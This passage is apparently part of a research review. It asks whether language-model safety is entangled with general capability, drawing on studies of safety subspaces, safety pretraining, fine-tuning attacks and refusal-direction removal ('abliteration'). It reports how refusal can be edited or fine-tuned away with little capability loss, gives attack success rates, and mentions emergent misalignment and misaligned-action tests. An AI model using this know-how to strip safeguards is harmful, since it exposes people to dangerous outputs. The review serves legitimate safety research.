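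Other recent work supports some separation between safety and capability. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes models that became less safe after further training in reasoning or medicine. The researchers restored the medical model's safety while keeping its medical performance, which would be difficult if the two were inseparable. *LSSF* (2026), a proposed defense, assumes that safety occupies a small part of the weights that developers can isolate from changes that reduce general ability.

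### Evidence for overlap

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied weight updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after a round of training. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, they identified the directions in which the weights changed most when training turned the raw text predictor into an aligned assistant. They then fine-tuned the assistants on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers.

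Harmful training and mathematics training put similar shares of their weight changes along the main alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have put a larger share there. The part of an update along these directions was also unusually effective, whether the training was useful or harmful, though its advantage over random directions was sometimes small. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping only the part of a harmful update along the top three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions.

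Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly, using a measure of overlap:

overlap = ‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W).

Here Q_V holds the k_V main directions of one update, and Q_W holds the k_W main directions of the other. Each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 if the space spanned by one set contains the space spanned by the other. With one direction in each set, the overlap is c², as in the worked example.

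The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own place in the model, the greatest overlap should have been between the alignment and harmful updates, because both change how safe the model is. In models that the researchers had trained only for safety, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most. Training on one thing apparently changes many of the weights that training on another would change.

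*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data systematically weakens safety. Random updates would almost certainly leave safety alone, because they would miss any small, fixed region in a space with billions of dimensions. But fine-tuning updates are not random, and they seem to favor directions to which the model is sensitive.

This is a problem for a developer who hopes to protect a safety region in a model before letting customers fine-tune it. Ponkshe and colleagues tested a version of this approach. They fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update along the alignment directions, which reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

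However, the overlap measure only covers directions along which the weights moved a lot, so it would miss a direction that controls refusal but accounts for little of the movement. The researchers' comparison of activations has a similar limitation. They gave models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics and two of harmful text, and compared the dominant patterns in the last token's activations. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. But these patterns probably have more to do with grammar, format and subject than with refusal, so the finding doesn't rule out the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

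*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different datasets lead to the same safety region. If a model has such a region, researchers should find the same weights whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. The team used four published methods, which search for individual weights, neurons (here, whole rows or columns of weights), layers, or weights in a small add-on trained for safety. The models included Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and had 2 to 13 billion weights.

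The researchers measured agreement as the number of weights or neurons present in all ten regions divided by the number present in at least one. Identical regions would score 1. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72, depending on the method, the model and the allowed region size. The add-on method scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. The researchers could not reproduce the layer method well enough to identify a region.

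These scores are low for a supposedly fixed part of the model, but they are far above chance. If each region were a random 1 percent of the weights, practically no weight would appear in all ten. A stable core therefore does seem to exist. When the researchers removed weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, agreement fell sharply, from 0.62 to 0.16 for the neuron method on Llama 2 7B. Agreement can fall this way only if the neurons common to all ten regions were more likely to matter for ordinary requests than the neurons found with only some datasets. The most consistent part of the safety region therefore seems to consist largely of weights that also matter for ordinary requests.

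Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in the datasets' subject matter. For the two methods that score individual weights, datasets about similar harms gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Adding a ninth similar dataset can therefore make a region look settled when it isn't. In one series, adding the last of several near-identical datasets reduced agreement by only 3.3 percent, but adding a different kind of dataset last reduced it by 23.7 percent. Li, Su and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency and do not dispute that the methods work in particular settings.

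### Why overlap need not make removal costly

These findings can all be true because activations, weights and weight updates are different things. A single direction in the activations can depend on weights in every layer. For example, a model might use different weights to recognize the danger in a request about drugs and in one about hacking, then produce the same refusal. Researchers would then find one direction in the activations, even though the regions they found in the weights would change with the dataset. Weight updates record how training changed the weights, which may not show where the finished behavior resides.

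The lack of a unique safety region also doesn't make safe behavior hard to remove. If several different sets of weights are each necessary for refusal, an attacker can remove refusal by disabling any one of them. The attacker may not even need to change those weights. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions while holding its most safety-critical weights fixed. With 50 examples, attacks succeeded 91 percent of the time when no weights were fixed and 85 percent when about two thirds of the model's weights were fixed. Fixing weights helped substantially only with 10 examples, where it reduced attack success from 53 to 23 percent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, the old mechanism may remain in place, along with any capability that depends on it.

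Ponkshe and colleagues' results show that a model can become more harmful without losing mathematical ability, even when the useful and harmful updates overlap substantially. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on the mixture of mathematics and harmful answers raised its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 and its accuracy on school mathematics from 74 to 81 percent. The harmfulness score was still near the bottom of a scale that runs to 5, so safety was not fully removed. The gain in accuracy is unsurprising because the training data included mathematics.

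If changing a model's refusal behavior damages its general ability, that is also unreliable evidence that the two overlap. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening an internal feature associated with refusal made a model more resistant to attack but lowered its benchmark scores. Strengthening an unrelated feature associated with philosophy lowered them too. The damage seems to have come from changing the model's internal activity so strongly, so it doesn't show that refusal has any special connection with competence. An experiment that finds a loss of ability after deleting a refusal direction needs the same kind of control, such as deleting an unrelated direction of similar strength.

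### Models that learned safety in pretraining

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models made safe in post-training, so it may not apply to safety-pretrained models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) warns that differences between internal representations may reflect training history. In its experiments, models learned to refuse both harmful questions and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching safety first substantially reduced general capability, while teaching it second preserved capability, even though the models learned the same two kinds of refusal in either order. *DANGERLENS* (2026) argues that models with the same refusal score can differ in how accessible dangerous concepts are inside them.

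*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that recognition of harm came first in the Qwen models it examines, as in OLMo-3. Neurons linked to refusal in the finished models already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones before any alignment training. Post-training mainly shifted their activation from the harmful words themselves to the end of the request. The studies of overlap have not tested whether safety pretraining changes this.

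Ponkshe and colleagues' main method would be hard to apply to a safety-pretrained model. It starts from the difference between the weights before and after alignment, and a model that learned safety alongside everything else has no separate set of pre-alignment weights. Wei and colleagues' method doesn't need one, so a researcher could use it to score the weights of SafeLM and of the matching model trained on raw text, then compare how many of the weights important to refusal also matter for ordinary tasks.

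The closest existing study, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), tests behavior. It compared versions of SafeLM trained with different parts of its recipe, along with four ordinary open-weight models. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after abliteration, which here meant deleting a single refusal direction. The version trained on rewritten web pages, without refusal dialogues or warning markers, refused the largest number of harmful prompts beforehand but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The version with the full recipe kept most of its refusals and changed least of the safety-pretrained versions.

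Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining the ingredients spreads safety signals across the model's representations. That would explain the result, but they inferred this from the surviving refusals and did not measure it inside the model. Their main results also include no capability scores. Spreading safety over many directions is different from tying it to arithmetic or reading, and we can't tell from the surviving refusals which happened, if either did.

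Qwen3, an ordinary model included for comparison, complicates the result further. It lost no refusals under the same edit, even though it had not gone through the SafeLM recipe. Either a model can resist this edit without safety pretraining, or the edit missed the direction that mattered for refusal in Qwen3. In that case, it may also have missed in SafeLM.

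## What survival through later training does and does not show

Most of the evidence that safety learned in pretraining lasts comes from training a finished model further on something harmless, such as arithmetic, and checking whether it still behaves safely. This is a gentler test than deleting a refusal direction, and several models have done well on it. But these experiments rarely remove the safe behavior, so they rarely show how much capability a model would lose along with it.

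Entanglement could help safe behavior survive harmless training, or it could make that behavior easier to disturb. If refusal and arithmetic depend on the same weights, for example, practicing arithmetic might strengthen those weights and protect refusal, or alter them and disturb it. Ponkshe and colleagues found that mathematics training and safety training change many of the same weights, which makes disturbance at least as plausible as protection. A supporter of entanglement could therefore cite either the survival or the loss of refusal as evidence.

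### SafeLM after arithmetic training

Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model pretrained on raw web text. Both models had gone through the same kind of safety training, and ordinary safety tests showed little difference between them because attacks on either one rarely succeeded. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, they report that attacks succeeded 38.8 percent of the time on the model pretrained on raw web text and 8.4 percent of the time on SafeLM.

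The researchers trained several versions of the model to see which parts of the method mattered. Pretraining on only the safest web pages gave a rate of 43.8 percent, worse than pretraining on raw text. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding the moral education articles lowered it to 20.0 percent. The warning marker accounted for the rest of the drop.

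Ignorance of harmful material doesn't explain why SafeLM's safety lasted, because the version that had read only the safest pages did worst. Weak pressure from the later training can't be the whole explanation either, because training on the same arithmetic eroded the ordinary model's refusals. SafeLM does seem to be more robust. Entanglement could be the reason, but so could the amount of safety text, since each new ingredient presumably added more of it.

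Sam and colleagues partly tested whether more safety data makes a model safer. The models trained on safety data from the start of pretraining saw the most of it, but they were the safest only with Safe Beam Search, the generation procedure that relies on the warning marker. Under ordinary text generation, the safest models before any post-training were those that started on the data after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. After arithmetic fine-tuning, starting at about 20 percent worked best.

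This also fits badly with the idea that safety lasts because it develops alongside competence from the beginning, but doesn't refute it. A model that starts on safety data after 20 percent of its training still has 480 billion tokens left to train on, and it acquires much of its competence during that time. Average scores on seven capability tests varied only from 35.6 to 37.2 percent across starting points. The researchers tested intact models, so these scores don't show how much capability the models would lose if their safe behavior were removed.

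### When robustness moves to another model

*Can Native Safety Travel?*, published in October 2026, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. After both models received the same safety training, one pass through the arithmetic problems raised attack success from 0.16 to 0.80 percent in SafeLM and from 2.58 to 14.16 percent in SmolLM2. Both final rates are much lower than those Maini and colleagues report, but SafeLM again held up far better.

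The researchers then used SafeLM to correct, token by token, SmolLM2's replies to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. They also trained SmolLM2 on ordinary instructions to keep it useful. After arithmetic fine-tuning, attack success against SmolLM2 rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points after ordinary safety training.

The student did not take on its teacher's weaknesses. It averaged 48.20 percent on four capability tests, about the same as the ordinarily trained SmolLM2 at 48.00 percent, while its teacher, SafeLM, averaged 27.42 percent. SafeLM scored only slightly above chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (26.56 percent, where guessing would score about 25), and on CommonsenseQA (21.13 percent, where guessing would score about 20).

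SafeLM is therefore a poor model for studying whether safe behavior is entangled with the abilities these two tests measure, because it has almost none of those abilities. The safety data probably isn't the cause, since in Sam and colleagues' experiments a model of the same size trained only on safe text, without the safety data, scored 21.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. Models trained this way do have other abilities. The version trained on safety data from the start scored 76.6 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing scores 50 percent. An experiment on removing SafeLM's safe behavior would need to use tests like PIQA.

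The transfer gives more reason to doubt that safety has to develop alongside competence. SmolLM2 had finished pretraining before it received anything from SafeLM, yet its safety survived later training much better than usual.

A supporter of entanglement could reply that the teaching created new entanglement in the student. Because the student was correcting its own sentences, training may have attached the safe behavior to representations it already used. One result gives this some support. When the researchers instead trained SmolLM2 on replies written by SafeLM, its attack success rate rose from 0.31 percent to 15.47 percent after the arithmetic training. If this explanation is right, though, developers can create entanglement after pretraining, and there is less reason to think that safety has to start early.

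*Can Native Safety Travel?* also shows that the kind of teacher matters. When the teacher had learned safety only in post-training, attack success against the student rose from 1.78 to 15.82 percent. Something about SafeLM's predictions made the difference, but it could be a more consistent or more widely applied habit of refusing rather than a link between safety and general capability. SafeLM, which reads only text, also helped a model that reads images as well. After fine-tuning on science questions, attack success against that model rose from 0 to 8.82 percent, while it reached 33.26 percent against the same model without SafeLM's teaching.

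The student didn't retain all of SafeLM's robustness. The attack success rate against SafeLM itself rose by only 0.64 points, so pretraining may provide something that the transfer didn't. The benefit was also smaller in models from another family. The attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama student ended at 11.86 percent, compared with 16.66 percent after ordinary safety training.

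The most demanding test replaced some of the arithmetic problems with harmful questions and answers, which do train a model away from refusing. When a tenth of the data was harmful, attacks succeeded 51.0 percent of the time against the student and 57.4 percent against the ordinarily trained model. When a fifth or more was harmful, the student had no advantage. Attacks on SafeLM itself succeeded only 23.2 percent of the time when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.8 percent when two fifths was.

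This is better evidence for SafeLM's durability than any of the arithmetic results, because this fine-tuning put pressure on the model's safe behavior. But the researchers measured capability only before this fine-tuning, and a model that still resists more than half of the harmful requests hasn't lost its safe disposition. We don't know whether SafeLM would have lost capability if they had continued until it complied with nearly every harmful request.

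### Early lessons that fade and late ones that last

Tice and colleagues measured a different disposition. Each of their questions describes a situation an AI might face, such as designing its own successor, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. After the same post-training, the model that was trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unmodified model. Both models had a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap was about as large on questions for which the researchers had written no training documents.

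This difference survived post-training, but little of that training targeted it. The researchers note that the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, while the questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. This mismatch may explain why the well-behaved model got slightly worse during post-training.

They also varied the stage at which the model read the documents. The table shows the percentage of the time each version chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for models without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless.

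| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Last tenth | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Last 1 percent | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misbehaving AI | Last tenth | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misbehaving AI | Last 1 percent | 73.5 | 45.7 |

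These results give some support to the idea that early training lasts. Documents about well-behaved AI had the largest immediate effect when they came in the last 1 percent of training, but post-training then undid about 14 points of it, compared with only 4 points when the documents had appeared throughout. However, the two versions ended up only 2 points apart, so post-training may simply pull well-behaved models toward a similar level wherever they start. When the researchers repeated the comparison on web text with most discussion of AI removed, the late documents did better, at 11.9 percent against 15.6 (lower is better).

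The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern either. The versions given the documents in the last tenth and in the last 1 percent got the same amount of text, but they finished 9 points apart. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The results for documents about misbehaving AI are even harder to reconcile with the claim. The model trained on these documents throughout pretraining ended up 8 points better than the unmodified model, and only the models trained on them late stayed worse. If dispositions learned throughout pretraining were hard to remove, the first model should have ended up worse too.

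Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, as in the study that added 4chan posts to pretraining. If they are right, this would weaken the entanglement argument, because long exposure could make a good disposition just as easy for an attacker to target.

The early documents did not reliably protect the models when later training did push against good behavior. The researchers fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and no type of pretraining consistently reduced it. After training on the financial advice, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI answered a question about ruling the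 world by recommending "absolute censorship".

The capability loss of 2 to 4 points isn't evidence of a special connection with good behavior either. The model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI averaged 45 percent on seven tests instead of 49 and scored 55 on PIQA instead of 66, while instruction following stayed at 62. But the model trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AI had similar losses, averaging 46 percent and scoring 54 on PIQA, so the losses probably came from adding the documents or changing the order of the training data.

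### When the behavior fades and capability stays

In work published in March 2026, OpenAI tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

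On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. In tests of ordinary conversation, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

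The three versions also had similar scores in science and programming, so none was noticeably less capable than the others. Most of the behavioral difference appeared only on the multiple-choice questions. This is some evidence against entanglement for this kind of document, but not strong evidence, because OpenAI added the documents after pretraining. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that starting earlier might work better. Given this result, Tice and colleagues' models may have retained an expectation about how an AI answers such multiple-choice questions, with little influence on what the models do elsewhere.

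*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) tracked capability while a behavior wore off. It studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence. That training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior, which the study measured in staged scenarios involving murder or exfiltration (secretly copying something out of a secure system). One version learned the philosophy only from sample answers, while the other was first trained on documents about it in midtraining.

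De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on harmless questions with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. At the worst point, the version trained only on sample answers had lost 88 percent of its improvement in behavior, and the midtrained version had lost 39 percent. Meanwhile, both versions' scores recovered on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. If the behavior were entangled with capability, those scores should have fallen as the behavior disappeared.

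De la Fuente and Conmy traced most of the initial drop in GPQA score to the source of the sample answers, rather than to a link between the behavior and general capability. The answers came from Claude, and training on another model's writing can damage a model's reasoning. When they mixed in Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions from the start, the model kept the behavior and most of its GPQA score. Using another Claude model's answers to the same questions did not help.

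The midtrained version is more relevant to the claim about pretraining. Its behavior was much more durable, but its capability also recovered as the behavior wore off. A behavior can therefore be durable without being linked to capability. This was a single training run with one main measure of capability, so the exact percentages could easily change.

### Drifting back toward pretraining

A behavior may survive later training because most of the training data taught it, whether or not it is linked to capability. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model disturbed by further training tends to drift back toward the behavior it learned from most of its data. They call this tendency elasticity. If most of the data was ordinary web text and only a little taught refusal, the model loses its refusals first.

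Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Take a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, and a small one D₂, such as safety examples. Now add a still smaller third dataset. Both of the first two become harder to compress, at rates related by

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, and l is the size of the third dataset divided by the size of D₂. Θ means the relation holds up to a constant factor. Compression of the smaller dataset therefore worsens more, roughly in proportion to how much smaller it is. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

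Tice and colleagues' unmodified model read 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during it, so k is about 138. Ignoring the constant, further training would damage the model's fit to the post-training text about 138 times as fast as its fit to everything else. If 100 billion of a model's 600 billion pretraining tokens were safety text, the ratio of other text to safety text would be only 5. The formula assumes a much larger ratio, but safe behavior would clearly last longer, simply because the model had read more safety text.

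Elasticity could therefore explain SafeLM's results without any shared representations. It also makes capability loss harder to interpret. By the same formula, damage to what the model learned from the other text would be about a fifth of the damage to what it learned from the safety text when the ratio is 5, and 1/138 of it when the ratio is 138. So a model that had read more safety text might lose more capability when that safety is removed, even if safety and capability shared no representations. An attacker could probably avoid much of this loss by including ordinary text in the fine-tuning data, since the formula assumes that the new data resembles neither of the old datasets.

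Ji and colleagues found in experiments that a model's performance fell quickly under further training, then much more slowly once it had returned to its pretraining behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they also found that models trained on more examples of good behavior started out better but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples.

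However, elasticity doesn't explain all the results. The formula treats all the data as if the model had learned it together, so the order shouldn't matter, but in Tice and colleagues' experiments it apparently did. They also tested for elasticity directly by fine-tuning their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. None of the models drifted back toward its behavior before post-training, including the unmodified model, so the documents about well-behaved AI can't explain the result. The test may just have been too mild, because the models had already seen the same multiple-choice questions, and plenty of Python, in earlier training.

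Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same kind of reversal without relying on the size of the pretraining data. In their account, a behavior is easier to reverse when the model expresses it in a narrow range of ways. In the simplest version of their formula, the force pushing a well-behaved model back is proportional to

Σ aᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the probability that the next token is i, given that the reply will be a good one. If every refusal begins with the same word, the sum is 1. If ten openings are equally likely, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and the force is a tenth as strong. SafeLM learned about harm from podcasts, textbooks and family conversations, so variety alone might have made its safety more durable. Huang and colleagues also found that a model relearns good behavior faster if it has learned it before, even after the behavior has faded.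 Some trace of earlier training can evidently survive without controlling what the model does.

How developers mix the data may also matter. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that spreading specialized text among general text keeps it from dominating any one training step, which helps a model generalize instead of memorizing. That would be a reason to include safety text in pretraining, but also to mix data carefully later on. In Tice and colleagues' successful late version, half of the text in the last 1 percent was ordinary midtraining data.

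### An experiment that could identify entanglement

A useful first test would be to remove refusal from SafeLM and from an ordinary model, then compare how much capability each loses. But SafeLM was also trained on more safety text, in more styles, mixed differently into its training, and any of these differences could explain a larger loss. A better experiment would hold them constant and vary only whether safety and useful knowledge are taught together.

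Researchers could pretrain two groups of models. In the linked group's data, each safety passage would also teach something useful that appears nowhere else, as when a parent explains both what lynching was and why it was wrong. In the unlinked group's data, the same facts and moral lessons would appear in separate passages. Both datasets would have the same number of tokens of each kind, in the same styles and at the same points in training, and both groups would then get the same post-training.

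The researchers would next remove the safe behavior from every model until it complied with, say, 90 percent of harmful requests. They would try the same range of methods on each model and keep the one that did the least damage. They would also give a copy of each model a similar amount of harmless training that left its refusals in place, because any further training can lower a score. If R is the capability lost in removal and S is the capability lost in harmless training, the effect of the link is

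E = (R_linked − S_linked) − (R_unlinked − S_unlinked).

Suppose the linked models lose 12 points during removal and the unlinked models lose 5, while harmless training lowers each group's score by 3. Then E is (12 − 3) − (5 − 3), or 7 points. If safety is entangled with capability, E should be clearly positive. If safety lasts only because of the amount, variety or mixing of the text, removal may be difficult in both groups, but E should be close to zero. E could also be near zero if writing facts and morals into the same passage failed to link them inside the model, so the experiment tests only this way of creating entanglement.

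The models would need to score well above guessing on the capability tests, and each group would need several training runs to separate a real effect from chance. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so three runs in each of the two groups would cost roughly $210,000, not counting any removal experiments.

They have also released their models, so researchers could run an easier first test. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining and the one trained on them only in the last 1 percent behave almost equally well. Researchers could train both to choose the misaligned action and compare what other abilities each loses. If the first model lost no more than the second, that would be evidence against the idea that early learning ties good behavior to competence. If it lost more, that link could be the reason, but so could its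 training on eleven times as many of the documents.

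## Capability lost when refusal is edited out of the weights

Refusal editing directly alters the weights that carry a model's internal refusal signal. It doesn't train the model on new examples, so if the model scores clearly lower afterwards, the edit itself caused the drop. Researchers have measured this loss in dozens of models. Nearly all of these models learned to refuse in post-training, and most of them lost very little capability.

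### Small losses in ordinary models

In the largest comparison, from November 2026, Young edited five pairs of older and newer models, such as OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.1. Each model was edited in four or five ways, which produced 42 edited models. Young tested the models before and after editing on MMLU-Pro, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a test of following instructions, and two tests of writing short programs. Averaged over the five tests, the change in score ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Young treats differences of one or two points as noise.

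A small capability loss means little if the edit failed to remove refusal, and some of the edits did fail. The ten original models refused 80.2 percent of 972 harmful requests on average, and the edited versions still refused 31.5 percent. Removal loss applies only to models that no longer refuse, so many of the 42 edited versions don't qualify.

Some of the edited models rarely refuse. One edited version of Gemma 4 refused 0.6 percent of the requests, compared with 89.3 percent for the original. It is one of the 42, so its average score fell by at most 4.2 points. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published. Four of them refused less often than the best version Young had made of the same model. One of the four, built from Qwen3.8, refused 1.4 percent of the requests, and another, built from OLMo 3.1, refused 0.7 percent. All four had average scores within a point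 of the original models'.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger model, with 320 billion weights. The model's refusals fell by 41 to 89 points on seven sets of harmful requests, with no detected change in capability.

Large losses do occur, but they don't track how completely the edit removes refusal. As a control, Young made another version of Gemma 4 that still refused about a fifth of the harmful requests but lost 21.4 points on average. The version that refused almost none of them lost at most a fifth as much. A researcher who tried only the damaging edit might have concluded that refusal in Gemma 4 was closely tied to general capability.

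These tests all measure harmless skills, but an attacker may care more about how well the model performs a harmful task once it complies, and there is less evidence on that. Young cites a study in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 and its score on a security task only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.50, so the edit didn't make the model less capable at that task. Editing can also make a model more useful in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Of the 42 edited models, 41 refused significantly fewer harmless requests than their originals did.

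### Is arithmetic especially sensitive?

An earlier study gives more support to entanglement. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) edited smaller models with several publicly available tools and compared their scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Three models have scores for the original and for three edited versions. Their MMLU and HellaSwag scores moved by at most 1.6 points, but their scores on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, varied much more.

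| Model | Original | First edit | Second edit | Third edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |

The first edit lowered Yi's score by 18.81 points, or more than a quarter. The standard error on this test was about 1.3 points, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. Young suggests that the parts of the model responsible for refusal may overlap with those responsible for mathematics.

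Yi's other results make that doubtful, because the second edit raised its arithmetic score slightly and the third barely changed it. If arithmetic depended on whatever produces refusal, every edit that removed refusal should have lowered the score. But Young's main refusal counts cover only the first tool, so the other two edits may have preserved arithmetic by leaving more refusals in place.

Mistral does not have this problem. After the first edit, it refused only 16 of 100 harmful requests, and each of its three scores changed by less than 0.3 points. DeepSeek also refused 16 but lost 4.47 points in arithmetic. Yi refused 25 and lost far more. The model that kept the most refusals lost the most arithmetic, but we would expect the reverse if the loss came simply from removing refusal. With only three models, this is only suggestive, and refusal and arithmetic may be more tightly connected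 in some models than in others.

The nine edited versions lost an average of 2.7 points on arithmetic. Without the one bad result for Yi, the average loss was 0.7 points. The claim that arithmetic is the most sensitive skill therefore depends heavily on one model and one tool.

In the later study, the largest losses were in programming instead. The largest drop on any single test among the 42 edited models was 13.2 points, in a version of OLMo 2 on one of the programming tests. The damaged control version of Gemma 4 lost 53.0 points on one programming test and 33.6 on the other, along with 9.7 on MMLU-Pro and 10.4 on following instructions. Its average loss over the five tests was 21.4 points, so its arithmetic score can have changed by only a fraction of a point, which means the edit didn't disturb a general ability to reason in steps.

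### Why longer answers can lose more

Arithmetic and programming both require a long answer in which one mistake can spoil the result. On MMLU or HellaSwag the model only has to favor the right option. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an answer is correct only if every step is correct, and that an edit raises the chance of a slip at each step from 1 to 2 percent. On a one-step question, accuracy falls from 99 to 98 percent. On a problem with 30 steps, it falls from

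0.99³⁰ = 74 percent to 0.98³⁰ = 55 percent.

The model has lost a quarter of its score on the long problem, about the same proportion that Yi lost in arithmetic. On a test of short questions, its score would barely change. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the calculation probably exaggerates the effect.

Long tasks are therefore better at revealing damage, but a large loss on them is weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems. The edit in this example makes the model slightly less reliable at everything, without targeting reasoning in particular, and the errors accumulate over a long task. An edit unrelated to refusal could have the same effect.

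One of Young's later results is consistent with this. Young measured how far each edit changed a model's replies to harmless requests, both at the first token and over whole answers. The change at the first token was essentially uncorrelated with the change in capability (−0.03), but the change over whole answers was correlated with it (−0.48), so models whose answers shifted further tended to lose more capability. Checking only the start of an edited model's answers can therefore miss damage that appears later in them.

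### Harder tests and models that reason at length

If small errors accumulate, the damage should be clearest in models that reason for pages before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) edited four such models: two small DeepSeek models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They tested the models on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for strong school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles.

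The edited models scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original score. The edit removed most refusals on 487 held-out requests, many of them borderline. The four models' refusal rates ranged from 29.8 to 93.4 percent before the edit and from 0.4 to 7.5 percent after it. Removal was less complete on 24 requests that all four had originally refused, where the edited models' average compliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

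Yamaguchi and colleagues read the losses as a sign of "partial entanglement" between refusal and general capability. The losses are the best evidence so far that removing refusal can reduce general capability in an ordinary model. Reasoning models plausibly differ from the others because they can decide whether to refuse while they reason. The researchers generated several chains of reasoning for each request and several answers from each chain. The outcome varied much less once the chain was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the compliance score fell from 0.045 to 0.003. OpenAI trained that model to think through its safety policies before answering, so its refusals use the same general process that it uses for mathematics.

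This applies less well to the other three models, which learned largely by imitating larger ones. When the outcome depended on the reasoning of the DeepSeek model built on Llama, the first sentence of that reasoning was often enough to determine it. That looks more like habit than deliberation. If refusing by deliberation caused the capability loss, GPT-OSS-20B should have lost more than the other three, but the range of 5 to 30 percent covers all four models and doesn't show whether it did.

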